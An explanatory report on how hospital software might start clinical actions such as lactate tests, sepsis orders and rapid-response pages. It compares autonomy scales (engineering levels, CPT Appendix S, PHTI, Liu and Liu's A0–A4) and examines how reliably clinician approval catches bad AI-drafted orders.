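# Degrees of AI autonomy in starting clinical actions in hospitals under clinician approval

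## How actions are started in a hospital

Hospital software can estimate, from the measurements in a patient's record, whether the patient is getting worse or needs a particular test. Usually the estimate appears on a screen, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. Some systems go further and request a blood test, page an emergency team, or change the rate of a drug infusion. A clinician may approve each action as it comes up, may have approved that type of action months earlier, or may only be able to cancel it. The less a person has to decide before something happens to the patient, the more autonomy the system has. In 2026, Liu and Liu proposed a scale of autonomy that runs from A0 (the software only informs) to A4 (it manages treatment and adapts as it goes).

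To see what software would take over, it helps to know how staff start things without it.

### Orders

Most of what a hospital does to a patient begins with an order, which is an instruction in the patient's record to run a test, give a drug, arrange a consultation or take some other action. The order must come from someone with the authority to give it. In the United States, state law and hospital policies determine who may order what. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the practitioner who gives an order, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to date, time and authenticate it promptly. In an electronic record, authenticating an order amounts to signing it. Ward nurses carry out most orders but do not write them unless they have specific permission.

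Doctors once wrote orders on paper but now mostly type them into the electronic record. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, defines electronic ordering as any system in which clinicians place orders electronically and which sends them directly to the recipient. A drug order goes to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks for allergies and interactions and releases the drug. A nurse on the ward then gives it to the patient. An order for a blood test goes to the laboratory and to whoever draws the blood, and the result appears in the record.

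Handwritten orders were prone to error. PSNet cites a classic study in which about 90% of inpatient medication errors occurred during ordering or transcribing, and a 2013 meta-analysis in which electronic ordering cut the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48%. It is less clear whether electronic ordering reduces harm to patients. Some hospitals with fully electronic ordering still have high rates of drug injury, and clinicians in usability tests easily bypassed the safety checks.

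Direct electronic transmission matters for automation because a program with the right permissions can send an order just as a doctor can, and the laboratory will process it the same way. A pharmacist reviews drug orders, but after a routine blood test is ordered, usually nobody is responsible for checking whether the patient needs it.

An order set is a prepared group of orders for one condition, which a clinician opens, edits and signs. It saves typing and jogs the memory, but nothing happens until the signature. A standing order removes that wait: doctors approve it in advance for every patient who meets written criteria, and staff can then start it without asking a doctor first. Canadian hospitals call this a medical directive. (American hospitals use all these terms loosely, and federal rules attach conditions to their use.)

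Lakeridge Health's *Emergency Department* (2005) is a directive of this kind from a hospital group in Ontario, last revised in September 2025. The emergency physicians authorise it, and nurses and respiratory therapists who have completed the training may use it. One of its tables covers adults with documented or strongly suspected sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. These patients typically have two or more signs from a list that includes a temperature above 38°C, a pulse above 90 and more than 20 breaths a minute. The table allows the nurse to order a long list of tests, and to give half a litre of intravenous fluid if the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 90 and there is no sign or history of heart failure, but it does not include antibiotics.

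The paperwork also separates ordering from authorising. The nurse enters the order as "per medical directive", listing their own name as the ordering provider and the patient's responsible physician as the authorising provider. An emergency physician must review every result, and a patient who leaves early stays on the department's tracking list until that review is done.

### Calls for help

Other actions, such as escalation calls, are messages or calls that bring more senior or specialised staff to a patient. Often these staff are a rapid response team, which some hospitals call a medical emergency team, made up of critical-care staff who see a deteriorating ward patient before the heart stops. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019) gives typical grounds for calling one: a heart rate over 140 or under 40, a breathing rate over 28 or under 8, a sudden change in mental state, or simply a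 staff member's serious concern.

Any staff member may call a rapid response team, and in some hospitals so may the patient or a relative. The requirements for placing an order are much stricter. According to PSNet's summary of the evidence, these teams slightly reduce unexpected cardiac arrests on wards but do not change overall hospital mortality. This may be partly because staff in some hospitals call them too rarely, and researchers have been developing bedside monitoring that would call the team automatically.

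### A patient overnight

For example, a woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At ten in the evening her pulse is 84, she takes 16 breaths a minute and her temperature is 37.3°C. By two in the morning these have risen to 104, 22 and 38.4, and by six to 114, 23 and 38.6. Her blood pressure, oxygen level and alertness stay normal throughout. She may have an infection, perhaps from a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel. She may also be in pain, short of fluid, or reacting to the operation in a way that will pass.

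The mildest action software might start for her is another set of measurements, which takes a nurse a few minutes and interrupts her sleep. The next step up is a blood test for lactate, a substance that tends to build up when tissues run short of oxygen. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international guidelines on sepsis, suggests measuring lactate in adults with possible sepsis, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. Blood cultures, in which the laboratory incubates her blood to see whether bacteria grow, can do more harm when they aren't needed, because skin bacteria sometimes get into the bottle and make the result look like an infection. The Campaign says cultures should be taken as soon as possible, ideally before the first antibiotic dose.

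A needless call to the rapid response team does the patient little harm, but it takes critical-care staff away from other patients. Antibiotics come last. They can cause allergic reactions and other side effects, their overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and a dose can't be removed once given. For patients without shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure), the Campaign's advice depends on how likely an infection is. If sepsis is probable, it recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is possible, it suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, it suggests withholding antibiotics and watching the patient closely. It grades the evidence for all three as very low in certainty.

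This ranking is based on how much harm each action would do if she is not septic. If she is septic, she needs the antibiotics most, and a system allowed only to repeat her measurements has done very little for her.

### Rules, models and agents

A trigger is the rule or model output that starts an action. The simplest kind is a fixed rule, and the best known on British wards is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. Staff give 0 to 3 points to each of six measurements (breathing, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and consciousness) and add 2 if the patient needs oxygen, according to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors. Anyone can work out the total by hand. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets the threshold at 5 or 6 for an urgent response, and at 7 or more for an urgent or emergency response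 from a team that includes critical-care skills.

At two in the morning the woman scores 4, with two points for her breathing and one each for pulse and temperature. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a registered nurse must assess her and decide whether to escalate her care, and the next routine readings may be four to six hours away. At six her pulse is faster and scores 2, which raises her total to 5. The nurse must now inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and ensure that staff take her readings at least hourly.

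Small differences in wording matter near a threshold. Shah and Heathcote, in *The Use of a Critical Illness Risk Assessment Tool*, a guideline for an English hospital, ask for rapid medical assessment at a total "greater than 5". Read literally, that leaves her total of 5 one point short. At Lakeridge, she would have had three of the listed signs by two o'clock, and an emergency department nurse who strongly suspected sepsis could have sent off the blood tests then.

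*Managing suspected sepsis*, from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, uses the same score to guide treatment of patients with a suspected or confirmed infection. At 5 or 6 points, they should have blood tests, including lactate and a culture, and a clinician should review them within an hour. At 7 or more, staff should give intravenous antibiotics within an hour of calculating the score, unless the patient has already had them for this episode. A person still has to suspect the infection. A high score indicates that a patient is ill and needs urgent review, but GPnotebook states that it does not provide a diagnosis. The NICE guidance dates from November 2025 and will be updated by *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2026), a NICE consultation draft from June.

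A trained prediction model does the same job with a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. It can use far more than six measurements, including laboratory results, age, the type of operation and how fast the pulse has been climbing. It gives a probability, such as a 12% chance that she will need intensive care within a day. People at the hospital then have to choose the probability that should trigger a response, and this threshold affects the system's behaviour about as much as the formula does. The nurse cannot recalculate the probability by hand, and a formula that fits one hospital's patients may fit another's less well.

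An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans several steps and carries them out through software tools. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* that agents differ from other AI "in that they take some action". He gives modest examples, such as making a call, "teeing up an order", or writing a summary for someone to review. For the woman on the ward, an agent might look up the operation note and her allergies, find that nobody has measured her lactate, and draft the request. People decide beforehand what follows from the number a rule or model uses or produces, but an agent works out part of that as it goes. The deployments in the Becker's article are mostly administrative. MUSC Health has agents that complete 40% of its prior authorizations (requests for an insurer's permission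 to treat) without human involvement.

A trigger's sophistication does not determine how much authority it has. A simple rule that sends test orders directly to the laboratory has more autonomy than an AI agent that can only draft them.

### Six steps from reading to result

Whatever the trigger, the action it starts goes through the same six steps. For the woman on the ward they look like this:

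1. Measure. A nurse or a bedside monitor records her pulse, breathing and temperature.
2. Predict. A rule or model turns the readings into a score or a probability.
3. Choose. Someone, or some program, picks the action that fits, for instance lactate and blood cultures.
4. Authorise. A clinician allows it, either for her in particular or in advance for all patients like her.
5. Carry out. The order goes to the laboratory and somebody draws the blood.
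6. Check the result. Somebody reads the lactate value, acts on it, and looks at whether she is any better.

An ordinary alert stops after "predict" (high risk of deterioration) or "choose" (consider a lactate test), and nothing further happens until a clinician reads it and agrees, which often does not occur. PSNet describes alert fatigue, in which users who get too many nonspecific warnings start to ignore even critical ones, as a likely reason why such software has only modestly improved adherence to recommended care. This makes it appealing to let the software go on to the next step.

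The Lakeridge directive already lets staff act without a new decision by a doctor. Physicians authorise the tests in advance, a nurse chooses and starts them, and a physician checks the results. If a program replaced the nurse, the authorisation would be the same on paper. But the directive requires a strong clinical suspicion of sepsis, which a nurse forms at the bedside, and the program would have only the readings. Using a program would not reduce the checking either, because if it started a test at four in the morning, someone would have to be there to read the result at five.

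### How often a trigger is right

Sensitivity and positive predictive value describe a trigger's accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 patients are on the wards one night and 50 of them have sepsis. The trigger fires for 120 patients, 40 with sepsis and 80 without, and misses the other 10 who have it. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing the action for whom the trigger fires, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of firings that are correct, here 40 out of 120, or 33%.

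The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. On wards where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same trigger would identify 8 of them if it still found 80% of cases. If it also still fired for the same share of patients without sepsis, it would produce about 83 false triggers. Its positive predictive value would drop to about 9%, even with the software unchanged. A hospital can lower the threshold to miss fewer patients, but this usually increases false triggers.

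On the first set of wards, 80 false triggers a night might be bearable if the software only requests another set of readings, but if it starts antibiotics, 80 people a night get a drug for a condition they do not have.

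## Degrees of autonomy

The best-known scale of automation comes from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank devised it in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) took it up again in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
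3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

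Most of the argument about hospital software concerns levels 4 to 7. At level 4, the software only recommends an action. At level 5 it acts once a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless someone objects, and at level 7 it acts and notifies the person afterwards.

The 2000 paper applied the scale separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The ten levels fit deciding and acting best, and for the other two the paper uses a looser range from low to high. Each system therefore gets a profile instead of a single number. For example, a bedside monitor might record the pulse every minute and calculate a risk score, but only be able to display a warning. It automates the first two functions almost completely and leaves all the deciding and acting to people. A simple rule that orders a blood test whenever a nurse enters a temperature above 38°C has the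 opposite profile. A person gathers the information and the system does hardly any analysis, but it sends the order without anyone's approval.

These functions match four of the six steps between a reading and a result: measure, predict, choose and carry out. Authorising is not a separate function, because the ten levels include it in the differences between levels 4, 5 and 6. This suits a pilot or a plant operator, who has authority over the whole machine, but it suits a ward less well, because the nurse who reads the suggestion is often not allowed to sign the order.

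### The American billing taxonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the list of codes American doctors use to bill for their services. The AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous so that code descriptions use these words consistently. *The Taxonomy of Autonomy* (2025), a guide from the software vendor Azodha, quotes the original definitions. Assistive software detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions. Augmentative software analyses or quantifies data to produce clinically meaningful output. Autonomous software interprets data and reaches conclusions independently.

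The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software offers a diagnosis or management options, and a physician or other qualified professional must act to implement them. At Level II, the software initiates the diagnosis or management options "with alert/opportunity for override", though a professional may still need to act. At Level III, the software initiates management, and a professional who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

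A program can count as "autonomous" here even if it cannot order anything, which most readers would not expect. A program that displays "72% risk of sepsis" is augmentative; LW Consulting, a firm that advises on billing, gives risk scores as an example of that category. If the program instead displays "probable sepsis, measure lactate", it is autonomous at Level I because it has drawn a conclusion and offered an option. Level II is vague on the point that matters most for hospital orders, because its wording fits both an order that waits for a signature and an order that goes out unless somebody stops it.

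The panel that maintains the codes accepted a revised text in May 2026. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the revision sharpens the definitions and keeps the core structure. The billing-policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) objected that the new text explicitly leaves "AI" undefined, so the taxonomy can be used to determine what type of AI a service is, but not whether it is AI at all. It also reported that the old and new versions were online at the same time, with no notice that they differed. By the AMA's count, the 2027 code set contains 43 AI-related codes, which describe services for payment and do not authorize software to act.

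### Scales for language models and for prescribing

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, grade medical language models from L0 to L3. In their examples, a model at L0 answers "What is MRI?" and gives no personal advice. At L1 it extracts the medication list from a discharge note. At L2 it answers a question about whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient, but takes no action. At L3 it gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. The scale has no level for orders sent without sign-off.

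This scale is meant to match the tests a model is given to the actions it is permitted to take. Exam-style questions are an easy way to check the factual knowledge that a model needs at L0 and L1, but an agent at L3 also has to use its software tools safely and leave a record that people can audit. Higher levels also keep the problems of lower ones. An agent that drafts orders can still invent a fact, as a model at L0 can, and the invented fact may end up in an order.

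The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, published its levels of autonomy in February 2026 after a workshop with health-system leaders, insurers, developers and federal agencies. They cover blood-pressure prescribing, mostly outside hospitals. At Level 1, a device displays blood-pressure trends and a clinician decides what to do. At Level 2, the software recommends a medication change or escalates out-of-range readings, and a clinician must approve. At Level 3, it sends patients instructions to change their dose according to an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. At Level 4, it starts and adjusts prescriptions with no clinician oversight.

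PHTI also lists the evidence at each level, which the other scales don't. Most existing tools are at Levels 1 and 2, where randomised trials have found better adherence to guidelines and modest reductions in blood pressure. Level 3 is rare, and the evidence PHTI cites for it comes from pilots of autonomous coaching programmes. Coaching is quite different from changing a drug dose. Level 4 is hypothetical, and no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration operates without oversight.

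### A0 to A4

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed the scale that fits hospital orders best, because it puts its boundaries at the points where an order changes hands. For the woman on the surgical ward, the five degrees would look like this:

- **A0, informational support.** The screen shows her readings since ten o'clock and her score.
- **A1, advisory decision support.** A message suggests measuring her lactate. A doctor who agrees has to write the order.
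- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** The software fills in the lactate order, and it goes to the laboratory once a doctor signs.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** The software sends the order itself, because she meets criteria that the hospital set in advance.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** The software runs this part of her care through the night. It orders tests, acts on the results and changes the plan as she responds.

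A system's degree of autonomy depends on its authority to execute the action and on whether a person authorises the action for the particular patient. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly a system influences decisions, how far its actions reach in time, and how far it can adapt its own scope, but these properties do not affect its degree. A message that doctors nearly always follow and one that they mostly ignore can therefore both be A1.

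Moving from A1 to A2 saves the doctor perhaps a minute of typing, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. At A1, a doctor who wants the test has to pick it, and may notice while doing so that the laboratory already has a sample. At A2, the doctor only has to sign a drafted order, and a mistake in the draft reaches the patient unless somebody spots it. Liu and Liu therefore require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, and to come before the order is released.

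Unlike an A2 action, an A3 action runs without that authorisation. No clinician decides on it for the particular patient at the time, though clinicians may well have approved the whole class of actions months before. A program that took over the nurse's part in Lakeridge's sepsis directive would be at A3, no matter how carefully the emergency physicians had drafted the directive.

Neither A3 nor A4 involves authorisation, but A3 is "bounded" and A4 is "adaptive". A pump that follows a dosing table written by doctors is bounded, while a program that draws up and revises its own treatment plan is adaptive. Many systems will fall between these two examples, and people classifying them will probably disagree more about this boundary than about the others.

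The paper is a viewpoint that illustrates its reasoning with applications to real and hypothetical systems. Liu and Liu write that these examples don't establish that delegated action is safe, and they leave it to independent evaluators to find out whether different people would give the same system the same degree.

### Where the scales disagree

The table shows where a lactate request for the same woman falls on each of the five scales. The placements are interpretations of the published definitions, and some are debatable.

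| What the software does | Ten levels (2000) | CPT Appendix S, original text | Ye and colleagues | PHTI | Liu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her readings | 1 | Assistive | L1 | 1 | A0 |
| Advises a lactate test | 4 | Autonomous I | L2 | 2 | A1 |
| Prepares the order for signature | 5 | Autonomous I or II | L3 | 2 | A2 |
| Sends the order unless a doctor cancels it | 6 | Autonomous II | None | 3 | A3 |
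| Sends the order, then informs the doctor | 7 | Autonomous III | None | 3 | A3 |
| Manages her treatment and revises the plan | 7 or higher | Autonomous III | None | 3 or 4 | A4 |

The scales put the rows in broadly the same order but divide them into levels differently. The engineers' scale has four levels for machines that act first, which differ mainly in what the person is told. PHTI puts advice and a prepared order together at Level 2, so it has no equivalent of the A1–A2 boundary.

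The same level number means different things on different scales, so a hospital learns very little from a vendor's claim of "Level 3" unless the vendor names the scale. Level 3 is a draft awaiting sign-off on Ye and colleagues' scale and a dose change without prior approval on PHTI's. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), it is the highest of three levels and covers an entire clinical workflow with minimal oversight, which no current system fully achieves. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the step from advice to delegated execution at Level 3. *BehaviorSFT* (2025), whose levels resemble those for self-driving cars, has software start standard protocols for common conditions only at Level 4.

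There is also disagreement about whether hospitals should aim for greater AI autonomy. PHTI's report argues that realising the full value of AI requires progress towards Levels 3 and 4. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a given action. Their assumption is safer for a hospital ward because PHTI offers less evidence for Levels 3 and 4 than for lower levels.

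### One product, several degrees

Liu and Liu assign a degree to each combination of task and action in a hospital's workflow, not to a product as a whole. Suppose the woman's score reaches 5 and a single program responds in three ways. It adds a repeat blood-pressure reading to the nurse's task list without asking anyone, which is A3. It fills in a lactate order for the doctor to sign, which is A2. It also displays a message suggesting the doctor consider antibiotics, which is A1. Calling the program "an A3 system" would overstate its autonomy over antibiotics, and averaging the three degrees would hide the differences between them.

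The same software can have different degrees of autonomy in different hospitals, because the degree depends on the workflow. One hospital routes the lactate order to a doctor's inbox, while another lets it go straight to the laboratory. The model is identical, but the changed setting moves the action from A2 to A3. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical software, would therefore grant autonomy separately for each combination of task type, care pathway version and hospital unit. Permission for one version of a sepsis pathway in intensive care wouldn't carry over to the surgical ward or to the next version.

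In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose dividing the work by patient as well. The algorithm would act autonomously on cases that meet defined delegation criteria and would only support the clinician on the rest. The same lactate order could be A3 for a patient with a clear pattern of readings and A1 for another whose kidney disease makes the readings hard to interpret. The scale can accommodate this, provided that the hospital includes the criteria in its description of the task.

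### Four hard cases

Suppose a doctor sees a sepsis order set with the boxes for lactate, blood cultures and a chest X-ray already ticked. If the same boxes are ticked for every patient, a committee chose them and no software has assessed this patient. If a program opened the set because the patient's score had risen, and ticked boxes to suit her, the program is at A2, because no order is sent until the doctor signs. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also treats drafting an order set for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency.

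On the engineers' scale, the set as a whole is at level 5 because it requires the doctor's approval. Each ticked test, however, goes ahead unless the doctor unticks it, which is closer to a veto at level 6. A doctor who signs twelve lines after reading four has given explicit, case-specific authorisation for all twelve but informed authorisation for only four. The workflow is designed as A2, but for the eight unread lines it works much like A3.

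In the second case, an order goes out after ten minutes unless somebody cancels it. The scales differ most clearly on this case. The engineers' scale has a level for this arrangement, one step above approval. CPT Level II covers it with the phrase "opportunity for override". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) would call it "human-on-the-loop", where the software acts and a person supervises and can intervene, as opposed to human *in* the loop, where a person approves the action first. On Liu and Liu's scale it is A3, because leaving an order uncancelled isn't explicit authorisation.

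A workflow belongs at A3 if it lets orders go out without a human decision. A doctor who reads the notice and lets the time to cancel run out has made a decision about that patient. But if the software sends 100 such notices in a week and doctors open only 60 in time, the other 40 orders go out with no human decision. If the record shows only that nobody cancelled, those 40 look the same as the rest. A2 requires the workflow to hold each order until a doctor approves it.

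An automatic page to the rapid response team is harder to place, because a page is both a message and an action. It doesn't change the patient's treatment, and the people who arrive make every clinical decision, so one could call it information and put it at A0. PHTI places the escalation of out-of-range readings at Level 2, where a clinician must approve the action, but an automatic page goes out without approval. The ten-level scale fits better because it has separate ratings for separate functions, so the call can be rated as automatic while the treatment decisions remain entirely with people.

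The degree of autonomy of an alert depends on whether it obliges someone to come. A notice on the ward's own screen, which the nurse may weigh against everything else she knows, is A0 or A1. A page that obliges critical-care staff to leave their other patients is itself an action, and it is A3 if it goes out without anyone's approval. The same applies to a program that alerts the medical team when a patient's NEWS2 score reaches the threshold, since it replaces a call that a nurse would otherwise have to make. The treatment that follows an alert is a separate task with its own degree.

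Every scale gives a model whose advice clinicians accept 99% of the time the same degree as one whose advice they accept half the time. The model is A1 if it only advises and A2 if it prepares orders for signature, since a person authorises each order. Liu and Liu can record the difference in acceptance separately, under decision influence.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well clinicians check the model's suggestions. Suppose they reject 10 out of 1,000. If only those 10 were wrong, the checking was perfect, but if 100 were wrong, clinicians approved at least 90 bad suggestions and the approval step did little. Even so, the acceptance rate doesn't justify reclassifying the model as A3, where nobody has to review the suggestions, because a doctor can still refuse them. But a hospital that reports only that "a clinician approves every order" has described the degree of autonomy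 and not how well the approval works. That depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

### What a degree leaves out

A repeat blood-pressure reading and a dose of antibiotics are both A3 if software starts them without approval. The letter does not distinguish between them, although a needless dose can do far more harm than a needless reading.

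*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) classified 557 publicly available "skills", packages that equip AI agents for particular healthcare tasks, by autonomy and clinical impact. Of the 244 skills at the middle autonomy level, delegated execution, 87 had no clinical impact and 20 drove clinical decisions. Because clinical impact varied this much within one level, the study calls autonomy an incomplete proxy for risk. Most skills at this level completed digital tasks such as summaries, so these figures are limited evidence about hospital orders in particular.

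In response, other papers add a second measure. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* combines autonomy with impact. Its example is two tools with the same autonomy level but different impact, one that summarises administrative matters for staff and one that explains a consent form to trial participants. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* proposes limiting what an agent may do according to how reversible and consequential the action is, and putting human review before the irreversible step instead of at the end. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots, proposes four separate entries for what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and who holds authority.

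Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a non-binding AMA framework from October 2026 for AI agents that perform clinical functions. The framework separates the consequences of an AI failure from what the AI may do. The AMA's billing taxonomy has no category for the consequences of failure.

Each scale records whether an action waits for a person, but not how long the patient can wait. A routine blood test can wait an hour for a doctor's approval without harm. For probable sepsis, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends giving antibiotics ideally within the hour, but an order at A2 may go unsigned while the ward's only doctor is in the operating theatre. Participants in PHTI's workshop argued that autonomous software should be compared with the care patients actually receive, not with ideal care. For an order raised at four in the morning, that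 care may include a three-hour wait for a signature. A hospital therefore can't assume that the lower degree is always safer. This doesn't make A3 right for antibiotics, since most of the patients for whom a trigger fires may not have sepsis.

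## What clinician approval means and how well it works

When a hospital says a clinician approved the woman's lactate test, it could mean any of four things. These meanings differ in what the clinician knew at the time and what he or she could still stop.

### Four forms of approval

Case-by-case approval means that a clinician authorises each action for each patient before the software releases it. The clinician can look at the patient's readings, notes and recent results, and can stop, change or postpone the order. How much the clinician knows about the case depends on how much of the record he or she opens. If nobody reviews the order, the software does not release it and the patient waits.

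With standing approval, clinicians authorise a class of actions in advance, under stated conditions. They know the criteria and, ideally, how often the trigger is wrong, but they know nothing about the individual patient, who may have been well when they gave the approval. They can rewrite or withdraw the approval for all patients, but they can't stop an individual action, such as one patient's blood test.

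Approval by silence means the action goes ahead unless a clinician cancels it within a set time. A doctor who opens the notice can know as much as one who signs case by case, and can stop the order completely. But if the doctor is in the operating theatre and doesn't see the notice, the order goes out anyway. Someone then has to stop it as they would any other order, for instance before the nurse draws the blood.

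With after-the-fact approval, a doctor signs once the action has started or finished. This doctor may know the most, because the lactate result may already be in the record, but can stop only what has not happened yet, such as the rest of an infusion or the next dose of a drug. The signature completes the record, and it may help future patients if somebody checks the signed orders for repeated mistakes. Whether it makes the signer answerable for the action is a legal question.

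On Liu and Liu's scale, only case-by-case approval keeps an action at A2. When the doctor is busy, case-by-case approval delays tests the patient needs, while approval by silence lets through unnecessary ones.

### The argument for approving every action

The usual argument for case-by-case approval is short. Software sometimes proposes the wrong action, a clinician looks at each proposal before it affects the patient, and the clinician stops the wrong ones. That works if four premises hold:

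1. The reviewer has the information needed to judge the order.
2. The reviewer has the time to use it.
3. The reviewer can spot the error.
4. The reviewer is willing to overrule the software.

A bad order gets through if any of the four premises fails. Suppose each premise holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold. The chance of stopping a bad order is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so about a third of bad orders get through. The 90% is invented, but a review process can be fairly good at every point and still miss many bad orders.

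Approval also doesn't catch orders that the software fails to propose. The sepsis trigger in the earlier example missed 10 of the 50 patients with sepsis. The software drafts no order for those 10, so the doctor has nothing to review, and their treatment depends on someone noticing the sepsis without the software's help.

### Information

A doctor who approves orders from another ward has the record but can't see the patient. The record may also be wrong, or the software may misread it. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of automatic referrals. Before any message went to a doctor, research staff checked each patient's chart and removed patients for whom the algorithm had recorded a risk factor that the chart did not support. A doctor who sees only the final score can't find such a mistake.

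People defer more to recommendations that are harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The obvious remedy is for the software to explain its recommendations, so that the doctor can see when one is wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested that remedy by giving 457 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians first judged two cases alone to set a baseline. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Roughly half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts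 of the X-ray the model had relied on.

With the standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the drop was still about nine points, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some of these explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. This should have made the clinicians suspicious, but it didn't help them much.

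These figures also give a rough estimate of how often a model's predictions can be biased before doctors are better off without it. If clinicians' accuracy rises 4.4 points with a standard prediction and falls about 9 points with a biased one, the two effects cancel out when about a third of predictions are biased. A model that is biased much less often would raise average accuracy, but clinicians would still be less accurate with the patients who get biased predictions, and these are the patients approval is supposed to protect.

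### Time

Suppose one doctor covers 100 ward patients on a twelve-hour night shift. The sepsis trigger in the earlier example fired for 120 patients in every 1,000, so it would fire for 12 of this doctor's patients. If the hospital runs five triggers of about that frequency, for sepsis, kidney injury and other conditions, they fire 60 times. If each firing drafts two orders, the doctor has 120 orders to review.

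An honest review means opening the record, checking the readings, looking for a recent result and deciding whether the test makes sense. At a minute each, the load is:

120 orders × 60 seconds = 7,200 seconds = 2 hours

Reviewing 120 orders at one minute each takes two hours, a sixth of a 12-hour shift. At ten seconds each, it takes 20 minutes. A doctor who skims has an hour and forty minutes more for patients who are visibly ill, and on most nights nobody will notice the difference. But if only a third of the triggers are right, as with the sepsis trigger, about 80 of the 120 orders rest on a false alarm, and ten seconds is very little time to recognize one.

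Clinicians may have less than a minute to review each drafted order. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts the load of a typical American primary care doctor at about 150 inbox messages in an hour and a half a day, or about 36 seconds each. Messages differ from orders, and some need only a glance, but a stream of drafted orders would compete for the same attention.

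Drafts can add work as well as save it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York whose system drafted replies to patients. They used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had extra text to read for messages they weren't going to answer. A program that drafts an order every time a trigger fires would create the same kind of work. Correcting a draft may not be quick either. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) says its researchers still have to measure how long doctors spend editing drafts.

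The hospital could reduce the load by making the trigger more accurate. If it halved the number of false triggers without missing more patients, the doctor would have 80 orders to review instead of 120 and could spend 90 seconds on each in the same two hours.

### Spotting the error

Giving doctors more time would not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint of a randomised trial, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes for six written cases, or twelve and a half minutes a case, which is more than they would usually have on a night shift. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

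Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, these averages may understate the harm from a wrong recommendation. The trial had no untrained group, so the results don't establish whether the training helped.

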